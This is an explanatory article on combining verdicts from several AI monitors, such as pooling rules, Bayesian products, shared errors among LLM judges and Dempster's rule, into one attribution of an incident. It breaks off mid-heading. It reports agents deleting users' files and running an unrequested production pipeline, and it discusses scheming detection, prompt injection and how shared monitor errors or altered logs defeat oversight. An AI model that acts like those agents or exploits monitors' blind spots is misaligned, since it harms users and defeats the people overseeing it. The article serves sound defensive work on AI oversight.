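# Combining the verdicts of several AI monitors into one explanation of an anomaly

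## Monitors, causes and the ways to combine reports

A monitor is a model or program that watches part of a system and reports what it detects. Companies that run AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) may use several monitors, since each covers only part of what an agent reads, does and writes. An anomaly is an unexpected event that calls for an explanation. When one occurs, the monitors may give different verdicts on its cause. A person or program must then combine the verdicts into a joint attribution, which is a single statement of the event's cause or causes. The procedure for combining them is called a combination rule.

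Such rules are much older than AI monitoring. Statisticians and philosophers have studied how to merge the probabilities that several experts give for the same question, a problem they call opinion pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the simplest rule to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. Genest and Zidek's (1986) review of the field, *Combining Probability Distributions*, already included an extensive annotated bibliography.

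### An incident with three candidate causes

Suppose an AI agent working in a customer's account deletes the customer's files. Investigators consider three possible causes. The first is an injected instruction, which someone planted in a document or web page and the agent obeyed as if it came from the user. The second is a tool fault, in which the agent asked for something harmless and the software did something else. The third is that the model itself chose to delete the files, with no outside interference and with tools that worked correctly.

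Deletions like this have happened. SC Media UK, in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (September 2026), reported a loss caused by junctions, which are links that look like folders. That is close to a tool fault. In another case, a law professor asked an agent to renumber pages, and it erased a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware, in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, quoted the agent's admission: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". The admission points to the agent's own choice as the cause, but it is only one more verdict, and a model can be wrong about why it acted.

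The cause matters because different causes need different remedies. After an injection, the operator has to block the source and find out which other agents read it. If a tool failed, it needs to be repaired, and if the model made a bad choice, the operator needs to tighten its permissions or use a different model.

### Detecting an anomaly and naming its cause

Most published work on combining monitors deals with detecting whether something bad happened. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) is typical. Its experiments scored language models on how well their ratings separated harmless runs from scheming ones, in which an agent covertly pursues aims its operators did not sanction, at low rates of false alarm. GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 2025 models, showed no significant difference. Such scores measure how often a monitor notices trouble,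 but not whether it could tell an injection from a broken tool.

Detection also has an easy combination rule, which is to raise the alarm if any monitor does. If each of three monitors misses a fifth of harmful actions, and they miss independently, all three miss the same action only 0.8% of the time. However, the rule increases false alarms. If each monitor independently flags 5% of harmless runs, about 14% of harmless runs set off at least one monitor. An operator who worries more about missing an attack than about spending an hour on a false alarm will accept that rate.

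The rule works because "alarm" and "no alarm" can be ranked by caution. Causes have no such ranking. If three monitors name three different causes, accepting any cause that a monitor names gives investigators the same list they started with. They could agree to treat every doubtful case as an injection, which may be wise in the first hour of an emergency, but that only settles which mistake is worse and leaves the actual cause unknown. The list is also ambiguous, since "injection, tool fault" may mean that either could be the cause, or that an injected instruction did its damage through a faulty tool.

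### Labels, probabilities and evidence

The crudest output that investigators can combine is the label, which only names a cause. They usually combine labels by voting, which works even when the monitors are closed products that output nothing else. But voting discards a lot of information, since a monitor that is 51% sure of a tool fault counts as much as one that is 99% sure.

Reporting probabilities preserves each monitor's degree of confidence. Each monitor assigns the candidate causes probabilities that sum to 1, and the combination rule merges these distributions. But a report of 0.4 for injection doesn't include the log it was based on or show whether another monitor read the same log.

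The remaining option is to reason from all the evidence the monitors observed. That evidence is often available. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes LangSmith as the most widely adopted tracing platform for applications built on language models. LangSmith records an agent's whole chain of execution, including the input and output of each model call. Reading all of it takes time and money, so people combine summaries instead.

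### The linear and the logarithmic pool

Write pᵢ(c) for the probability that monitor i gives to cause c, and give each monitor a weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to one. The linear pool is the weighted average:

p(c) = w₁p₁(c) + … + wₙpₙ(c)

The logarithmic pool, also called geometric, multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

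p(c) ∝ p₁(c)^w₁ × … × pₙ(c)^wₙ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The two rules diverge when one monitor gives a cause a very low probability. Suppose three monitors have equal weight. Two of them report 0.4 for injection, 0.5 for the tool fault and 0.1 for own choice, and the third reports 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10. The linear pool then gives injection a probability of 0.27, and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.14. If the third monitor had reported zero for injection, the logarithmic pool would have given injection a probability of zero whatever the others reported. Dietrich and List therefore define that pool only for experts who give every possibility a probability above zero.

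An operator might want to trust the tool monitor more about tool faults and the input monitor more about injections. This is impossible in general with a linear pool, which takes a weighted average of the monitors' probabilities. Dietrich and List explain that weights that vary from one event to another can produce numbers that no longer add up as probabilities must. When there are more than two possibilities, linear pools are the only rules that leave unanimous opinions unchanged and also make the pooled probability of each event depend only on the individual probabilities of that event. Aczél and Wagner proved a result of this kind in 1980, and McConway did so in 1981.

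A second weakness of averaging is that, when investigators rule out a cause, the attribution can depend on whether the operator removes that cause before or after averaging. Suppose one monitor reports 0.80 for injection, 0.18 for the tool fault and 0.02 for own choice, another reports 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, and a forensic check then rules out injection. If the operator averages the reports and then removes injection, own choice leads by 0.65 to 0.35. If the operator removes injection from each report and then averages, the tool fault leads by 0.56 to 0.44. With the logarithmic pool, the tool fault gets 0.62 in either order.

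*Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) gives the general reason. Under logarithmic pooling, ruling out some possibilities doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the rest. If the weights also sum to one, the pool is "externally Bayesian", meaning that new information common to all the experts has the same effect before pooling as after it. Dietrich and List point out that without this property, someone who controls when a fact comes out can steer the group's conclusion.

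Still, the logarithmic pool is not right for every panel. Both pools preserve unanimity, so if all the monitors report the same distribution, that distribution is the result. This is appropriate when the monitors have read the same material, but Dietrich and List show that it fails when each expert has private information. If every member of a climate panel starts from a much lower probability and reaches 0.9 on separate grounds, those grounds together support a probability above 0.9. An average cannot exceed its highest input, so it cannot reflect the combined strength of the panel's evidence.

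### The Bayesian product

Probability theory supplies the rule for private evidence. Let p(c) be the prior, the probability of cause c before anyone counts any monitor's evidence, and let eᵢ be what monitor i observed. Assume that the monitors share the prior and that their evidence is independent given the cause: once the true cause is fixed, one monitor's observation has no bearing on what another will observe. Bayes' theorem then gives

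p(c | e₁, …, eₙ) ∝ p(c) × p(e₁ | c) × … × p(eₙ | c)

The monitors report p(c | eᵢ), the probability of the cause given the evidence, whereas the formula needs p(eᵢ | c), the probability of the evidence given the cause. Applying Bayes' theorem to each monitor separately, p(eᵢ | c) = p(c | eᵢ) × p(eᵢ) / p(c). The factor p(eᵢ) is the same for every cause and drops out in the rescaling. Each of the n monitors therefore contributes its report divided by the prior, and the single prior at the front cancels one of those n divisions:

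p(c | e₁, …, eₙ) ∝ p(c)^(1−n) × ∏ p(c | eᵢ)

where ∏ stands for the product over all n monitors. Dietrich and List reach the same correction, a division by the prior to the power n−1, from an axiom. It should make no difference, they require, whether one member learns a fact before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Only multiplicative rules meet that requirement. The result has turned up a long way from expert panels, too: *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states* (2011) derives a multiplicative pool for two observers who share a prior and hold conditionally independent data.

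### Three identical reports

Suppose injections caused 20% of past incidents like the deleted files, tool faults caused 60% and the model's own choice caused 20%. Three monitors examine the new incident, and each reports a probability of 0.4 for injection, 0.5 for a tool fault and 0.1 for the model's own choice.

All three monitors vote for the tool fault. Both pools return 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, whatever the weights, because the reports are identical. Under any of these rules, the investigators would repair the tool.

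The product depends on what lies behind the reports. Suppose the first monitor reads the documents the agent took in, the second its tool calls and the third its written reasoning, and each finds a small oddity of its own. Suppose also that an oddity of that kind appears in 48% of injections, 20% of tool faults and 12% of cases of own choice. A monitor that starts from the priors and finds one such oddity arrives at exactly 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. With three monitors the formula cubes each report and divides by the square of the prior:

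- injection: 0.4³ / 0.2² = 1.600
- tool fault: 0.5³ / 0.6² = 0.347
- own choice: 0.1³ / 0.2² = 0.025

Rescaled to sum to one, these values give injection a probability of about 0.81, the tool fault about 0.18 and own choice about 0.01. Injection is the most likely cause by a wide margin, even though every monitor ranked the tool fault first. Each monitor had doubled the probability of injection, from 0.2 to 0.4, and lowered that of the tool fault from 0.6 to 0.5. The tool fault led each report only because its prior probability was so much higher. Each oddity favours injection over a tool fault by 2.4 to 1, so the three together outweigh the prior odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a tool fault.

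Adding more monitors would not correct the vote. If ten monitors each reported such an oddity, all ten would vote for the tool fault, even though the odds would favor injection over the tool fault by more than 2,000 to 1.

Multiplying the reports without correcting for the prior is also wrong. It gives the tool fault a probability of 0.66, because each report already includes the prior and the multiplication counts it three times. Dietrich and List allow the uncorrected product only when the experts share no background information and so start by treating every possibility as equally likely. That condition is rarely met here, because incident records usually show that some causes are more common than others.

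If all three monitors instead read the same log and found the same oddity in it, the second and third reports add no evidence. The probabilities remain 0.5 for the tool fault and 0.4 for injection, so both pools give the correct answer. Applying the product here would count the same evidence three times and turn one weak clue into apparent near-certainty.

| Rule or situation | Injection | Tool fault | Own choice |
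|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Vote | none | 3 votes | none |
| Linear or logarithmic pool | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Product without the prior correction | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.005 |
| Bayesian product, three separate pieces of evidence | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Two monitors share a log, the third has its own | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| All three monitors share a log | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

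Each monitor reports the same three numbers in every row below the prior, so an investigator has to determine which situation holds from the monitoring set-up. Three language models that all read the same execution trace, which is a cheap and natural arrangement, belong in the last row.

### Between one piece of evidence and three

Most real monitors fall somewhere in between. They may read different logs that record the same event, or they may be copies of one model that misread a log in the same way. Dietrich and List concede that neither the logarithmic pool nor the simple product is justified when some experts share information that others lack, or when the experts' private information is correlated. Statisticians have studied dependence for decades, and *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* builds a consensus model that explicitly allows for it.

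For the deleted files, suppose the three reports carry as much evidence as k independent ones, where k, the effective number of votes, lies between 1 and 3. The odds of injection against a tool fault are then 2.4^k / 3, so injection becomes the more likely cause once k exceeds about 1.25. Measurements on panels of language models have shown that they share errors, but a tool fault would remain the more likely cause only if the monitors' errors overlapped almost completely.

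When k is unknown, one compromise is to average the forecasts and then move the average away from a known prior by a constant factor. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) finds that this gives robustly good results. In the example, the average is 0.2 above the prior for injection and 0.1 below it for each of the other causes. Multiplying those gaps by 1.5 gives 0.50 for injection, 0.45 for the tool fault and 0.05 for own choice. Injection is still the most likely cause, but 0.50 is a much more cautious estimate than 0.81. The ranking depends on the factor, though, since a factor below 4/3 would have left the tool fault in front.

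A more ambitious approach, called supra-Bayesian, treats the verdicts themselves as data. A decision maker estimates how probable this particular set of reports would be under each cause and updates a prior accordingly. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* lists this approach alongside the linear pool as one of two main classes of method. Correlated errors need no special treatment because the model of the reports already includes them. That model is hard to obtain, however, and Dietrich and List doubt that a group could find one so rich or agree on it. Operators of AI monitors are somewhat better placed than a committee of human experts because they can rerun the monitors on old incidents and tabulate the reports, provided that someone has established the true causes of those incidents by other means.

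When monitors contradict each other outright, a single pooled figure can hide their disagreement, which is the most useful fact about the case. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for combining expert opinion in statistics, recommends measuring how far the experts' distributions overlap and reporting the disagreement separately when the overlap is low. This is good practice, but it does not help with the deleted files, where the overlap is perfect and the pooled answer can still be wrong.

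### The requirement of total evidence

The product and the ban on double counting are both based on the requirement of total evidence, which is that the probability of a hypothesis should rest on all the relevant evidence available. Its usual source is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. *On the application of inductive logic* (Carnap, 1947) discusses how to use inductive logic in practice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* places the famous statement of the requirement in his 1950 book. For a panel of monitors, the total evidence is everything that any of them observed, counted once, including observations that did not fit their verdicts.

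In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked why more evidence should be better, using the example of a racehorse called Eclipse. One probability of a win follows from the fact that the champion jockey will ride, and another from that fact together with much else. If probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, both figures are correct, and it is unclear why a bettor should prefer the second. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the reply that I. J. Good published in 1967. A person who acts now has to pick one act for all the possible outcomes of an observation, while a person who first makes the observation, if it is free, can pick the best act for each outcome. An average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, so in expectation looking first is at least as good, and it is strictly better if some outcome would change the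 choice. Good extended the argument to evidence already in hand by treating it as a record that a person can consult with almost no effort. Torsell shows that Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had all reached versions of the result earlier.

In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz (2025) gives an example in which rain has a probability of 0.2, rising to 0.95 if the barometer falls and dropping to 0.15 if it does not. Carrying an umbrella gains 3 units in rain and loses 1 on a dry day. Without the barometer, it is best to leave the umbrella at home, which has an expected value of zero. With it, the walker takes the umbrella only when the barometer has fallen, and gains an average of 2.8 units on those days. Schurz's figures imply that the barometer falls on one day in sixteen, so checking it gains an average of 0.175 units a day. The proof requires that making the observation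 subtracts almost nothing from the payoff. Schurz also applies the requirement to two weather forecasters who disagree, and concludes that we should not rely on one and ignore the other.

Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, criticized the requirement. He considered a man named Jones who is known to be between 50 and 60 and also between 55 and 65. The the first range gives a higher probability that he will live another fifteen years than the second. The standard answer was that each inference neglects part of the evidence. Suppes replied that no special principle is necessary, because the two conclusions conflict only if one forgets that each is conditional on different information. He also doubted that anyone could follow the requirement to the letter, since many working statistical procedures leave out data that would be too unwieldy to use. Similarly,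 if one monitor puts the probability of injection at 0.4 given the tool log and another puts it at 0.1 given the agent's reasoning, the two reports do not contradict each other. Choosing between them is a mistake, because investigators want the probability given both. Monitors may also be unable to follow the requirement to the letter, since an agent's full record may be longer than anybody will read.

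When the stakes are high, there is still a strong reason to read the evidence behind the reports. Suppose the input monitor's records show that the agent opened the suspicious document at 10:42, and the tool monitor's records show that the deletion ran at 10:39. Neither time is informative alone, so neither monitor changes its probabilities, but together they show that the document could not have caused the deletion. The product rule would still put injection at 0.81, because it uses only the reports and assumes that the evidence behind them is independent given the cause. No rule that takes only those probabilities as input can recover a fact that never affected them. Researchers have divided evidence among AI agents to test whether they bring such scattered facts together when they talk to one another.

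Anyone who assesses a joint attribution should therefore first ask whether it combined labels, probabilities or the observations themselves. They should also ask who or what decided between conflicting verdicts, since a fixed rule, another language model and a human investigator fail in different ways. The third question is what was assumed about independence, which often goes unstated. In the example, changing that assumption raised the probability of injection from 0.40 to 0.81, although the reports stayed the same. Finally, they should ask how the result was checked, and whether the check used all the logs or only the verdicts drawn from them.

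## Nine language models voting: how shared errors weaken a majority

The usual argument for counting monitors' votes rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and voters who each have the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct one. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so that whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these assumptions, a majority vote among an odd number of voters becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 90% of the time.

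Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that anything that influences two votes can correlate them, and voters usually share evidence, concepts and methods. For example, two jurors who have never met make the same error if they believe the same lying witness. Votes can be independent if we compare only cases in which the shared influences are the same, but then the theorem's other condition, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, fails when the shared evidence is misleading. *Jury Theorems* therefore prefers a version in which even an enormous majority can be wrong. According to *Odds Law* (2026), as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the proportion of situations in which a shared factor pushes each voter's chance of being right below one half.

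In the case of the deleted files, an attacker who had altered the tool log could mislead every monitor that read it, and adding more monitors that read the same log would not help.

### A panel of nine judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real language models are from independence. The panel had nine models from seven developers, all dating from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

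The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers in one word whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. This is closer in form to attribution than to anomaly detection, because the judge picks one of several unranked labels. The 1,000 items came from a collection in which 100 people had labelled each one, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. Equal numbers of items had low, medium and high human disagreement. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items.

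Kohli recorded each judge's errors as 1s and correct answers as 0s, then computed the correlation between these lists for all 36 pairs of judges. If the judges made errors independently, the correlations would be near zero. The mean was 0.391. The lowest correlation, 0.161, was between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. The highest, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

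### From correlation to effective votes

To see what a correlation of 0.391 costs, consider the share of the panel that gets an item right. If k judges are each right with probability p and their errors have an average correlation of φ, the variance of that share is

p(1−p)/k × (1 + (k−1)φ)

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. For n independent judges it is simply p(1−p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

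n_eff = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

Kohli takes this formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. For the panel it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges would barely help, because the result approaches 1/φ, about 2.6 here, as k grows. The average panel of five drawn from the nine was already worth 1.96 votes. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand would be worth about ten independent voters.

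The formula treats all pairs as about equally correlated. Kohli checked this with a second method that doesn't need the assumption and got 2.16. More seriously, the formula describes the spread of the vote share and does not determine how often the majority is right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, points out that even with three voters, the majority's accuracy also depends on how often all three are right together, which pairwise correlations do not determine. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that pairwise correlation understated how often they all failed together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions.

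### What independent judges would have achieved

Kohli therefore used a simulation to estimate how much accuracy the majority lost to shared errors. Kohli built three confusion matrices for each judge, one each for easy, medium and hard items, with difficulty measured by human disagreement. Each matrix recorded how often the judge gave each label when each label was correct. The simulation drew every judge's vote on every item from the relevant matrix, independently of the other judges' votes, and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times per item. The simulated judges made the same kinds of error as the real ones, at the same rates, but their errors coincided only as often as chance and the three difficulty levels would produce.

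The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, 71.8%. The simulated figure is plausible, since a rough calculation gives about 95% for nine independent voters who are each right 68% of the time and whose errors are split evenly between two wrong labels.

Item difficulty explains little of the 22-point gap. Three levels of difficulty account for 6.8% of it, and ten finer levels for 13.5%. Some of the rest may come from items that are hard for models but easy for people, since the simulation includes only human difficulty. The cause matters little to an operator, because monitors that fail together are a problem either way.

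All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. With independent errors, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were correct, compared with 63.1% of majority verdicts when at least one judge dissented. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more reliable, but about one in eleven was still wrong, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on roughly one in 5,000.

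Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets, again with 1,000 items each. SNLI uses the same task with different texts. In AlphaNLI, the models choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two chatbot replies. The first row below shows the main experiment.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent prediction |
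|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

AlphaNLI's task is the closest of the four to naming a cause, and the panel was worth fewer than three independent votes there too. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hardly changed the main result. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, though that estimate uses ten labels drawn at random from the pooled human answers, not labels from the same people on every item.

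The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct labels to find out which judge was best. It was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on at least two others. On the main dataset, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. An operator with no record of solved incidents might reasonably prefer the panel.

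### Dawid and Skene's method

If some judges are better than others, a combination rule could give them more influence. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to do this without any correct labels. It has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually from the majority or from the share of votes for each label.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate how common each label is and what each judge's confusion matrix looks like.
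3. Use those estimates to recompute the probability of each label for each item. This is Bayes' theorem, with the judges' verdicts as the evidence, so a judge with few estimated errors moves the result more.
4. Return to the second step with the new probabilities, and repeat until they stop changing.

Like the Bayesian product, the third step assumes that verdicts are independent given the true label. A small example shows what can happen when monitors share errors. Suppose five monitors examine 100 incidents, each either an injection or a tool fault. Three run the same model on the same log and always give the same verdict, which is right on 70 incidents. The other two are each right on 90, and their errors are independent of each other's and of the first three's.

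The three identical monitors win every vote, so the first guess is their verdict. In the second step they agree with the guess on all 100 incidents, and the method estimates their error rate as zero. The fourth monitor agrees with the guess on only 66 incidents, 63 where both are right and 3 where both are wrong, so the method estimates its error rate as about a third, although the true rate is a tenth. The same happens to the fifth. Further steps change nothing. The method assigns complete confidence to answers that are wrong on 30 of the 100 incidents, and it rates the two best monitors as the two worst. An operator who counted the three copies as one vote would be right on about 94 incidents.

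Kohli's results are milder. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly below the plain majority. It did best on AlphaNLI, where accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 10.5% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy gave 72.2% on the main dataset and no gain on the others. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this weighting requires correct labels. Kohli concludes that established methods close at most 11% of the gap.

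That conclusion is convincing for Dawid and Skene's method but less so for weighting judges by accuracy. On the main dataset the judges' accuracies range only from 0.64 to 0.72, so a smaller group of judges can never outvote a larger one. Even the four best judges have a combined weight of 2.78, against 3.30 for the five worst. The weights can therefore do little except break ties, and only 11 of the 1,000 items were tied. A scheme that also accounted for correlations between judges did better in places, closing 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, but it lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli leaves it out of the 11% figure because it was unstable.

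### Modelling what the judges have in common

Another approach estimates the shared influences and removes them. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026; workshop version 2025) assumes that judges' scores reflect the true quality of an answer plus hidden confounders, such as a common liking for long or technical text. It uses the statistical dependence among the scores to separate links between particular judges from factors that affect many judges at once. It then takes the strongest of these factors to be quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it. A variant for yes-or-no questions sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent given the hidden factors, and uses the pattern across the groups to recover both quality and the confounder.

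Zhao and colleagues tested this method on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. It cut the error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. On one set of choices between two summaries, it was right 81.4% of the time, against 60.0% for the majority. Their results also confirm that Dawid and Skene's method is risky. It beat the majority on three of six datasets, but on two others it scored about 55% where the majority scored 70%.

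Kohli argues that methods of this kind face the same limit, but did not run CARE. CARE's panels consisted of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, whose biases may be cruder and easier to remove than those of frontier models, so its results don't contradict Kohli's. The main risk is that CARE chooses the strongest factor. If a shared bias affects the judges' judgments more than actual quality does, the method will treat the bias as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest a small set of human ratings as a safeguard. For incidents, that would mean some cases whose causes investigators have already established.

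### Mixing model families

The evidence for panels is strongest when the members come from different developers. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed PoLL, a panel of smaller models from several families, which outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli explains that they compared the panel with the average judge rather than the best one. A panel can beat the average judge without beating the best one, as Kohli's did.

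Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested a task closer to the work of real monitors and used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers inserted failures, such as exposed passwords and unauthorized deletions, into records of coding sessions. Sixteen models then rated the severity of 2,904 records from 1 to 10. Averaging the ratings of different models consistently beat asking one model several times, and two cheap models together often beat one expensive one. The best single judge, Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings. Adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between two GPT models. All the best combinations mixed models from different families.

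The gain is small, and Apollo Research describes it as an upper bound because it chose and scored the best combinations on the same data. The reference ratings also came from other language models. Most importantly for attribution, these judges gave numbers. If one model rates too severely and another too leniently, their average may be about right. Verdicts about causes can't be averaged this way. If the true cause is the model's own choice, but one monitor blames an injection and another blames a tool fault, combining their verdicts does not produce the right answer. Even with numbers, averaging fails when all the models err in the same direction. In one session, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline. The reference severity was 8, and the seven models whose scores Apollo Research lists gave between 2 and 7.

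How much does mixing families reduce shared error? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between two judges' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both accept the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues observed the same fall in correlation when they paired models from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. The rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with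 another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Including models from different developers on a panel is useful, but using a more accurate judge from the same developer may help more.

Better models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among individually accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

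### Tests on newer models

Language models from 2026 still share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for fixed answers and writes no text. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The vendors' more expensive models repeated the errors 94.8% of the time. No jury of these judges was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Some of the errors may be matters of taste, because the human raters disagreed about most of them.

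When an anomaly has several possible causes, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the mistaken monitors split their votes among the others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

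The most extreme figure comes from *Unanimously Bullish*, in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors were independent. The 64.9% figure implies that a single model was right about 60% of the time, so voting did not improve accuracy.

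### From labels to causes

The judges in all these panels saw the same input. Monitors that watch different parts of a system may be less correlated, but Kohli's figure of 2.18 can't be used to estimate how much less. If three models read the same execution trace, their setup matches Kohli's, and it would be rash to assume that they are more independent than his judges were.

The difference can change the verdict in the case of the deleted files, where injection became the likelier cause once the three reports were worth more than about 1.25 independent votes. Three monitors are worth 1.68 votes at Kohli's average correlation, which favors injection by about 1.5 to 1, but the correlation in the trading study favors the tool fault by about 1.2 to 1. These odds are rough because Kish's formula measures the spread of votes, not the strength of evidence. Still, the likelier cause depends on the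 correlation, so an operator needs to measure it rather than guess. Kohli's estimate became stable after 200 to 300 items, and few operators will have that many incidents with known causes.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They put a claim and its opposite to each judge separately. If two judges both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. An operator could ask each monitor, in separate sessions, whether an injection caused the deletion and whether something else did. This gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it misses cases where monitors consistently accept the wrong cause and reject the right one.

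Condorcet's other condition, competence, is also harder to meet when monitors vote on causes. Tool faults made up 60% of past incidents in the example, so a monitor that always blames the tool is right 60% of the time but never about an injection, and a vote among a thousand such monitors would be no better. Kohli's panel had a similar weakness. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, more than half of the errors were choices of "contradiction" when another label was correct. An operator should therefore check how often the monitors are right about each cause before trusting their vote.

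Many review procedures send a case to a human only when the monitors disagree, so they miss unanimous mistakes. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested three small models from 2024 and 2025 on factual claims with altered numbers. The majority accepted 42.7% of the false claims. Checking only the claims on which the judges disagreed still let 20.1% through. When the judges were given a trusted reference text for every claim the majority had accepted, they let none through. On scientific claims, where the reference was a published abstract, unanimous errors fell from 10 in 190 to none, though the judges' remaining errors were still somewhat correlated. A wrong cause is seldom as easy to refute from an incident log as a wrong date is from an encyclopedia. Still, giving the monitors more of the evidence, including evidence that other monitors hold, can change the errors they share, whereas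 reweighting their votes cannot.

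## Two confident experts who contradict each other: Zadeh's example and belief functions

In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh reviewed a book on the mathematics of evidence and criticised its central rule for combining evidence with a thought experiment. Two doctors examine a patient with neurological symptoms. The first gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Combining their opinions with the book's rule gives a tumour a probability of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

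*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) applies the same numbers to a system failure with three suspect components. One expert blames component A and the other blames component C, but Dempster's rule assigns the failure to component B. In the case of the deleted files, suppose the input monitor reports 0.99 for injection and 0.01 for the model's own choice, while the tool monitor reports 0.99 for a tool fault and 0.01 for the model's own choice. The rule then attributes the deletion to the model's own choice with probability 1. An operator who believed this would replace the model and leave both the suspicious document and the suspect tool in place.

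### Mass on sets of causes

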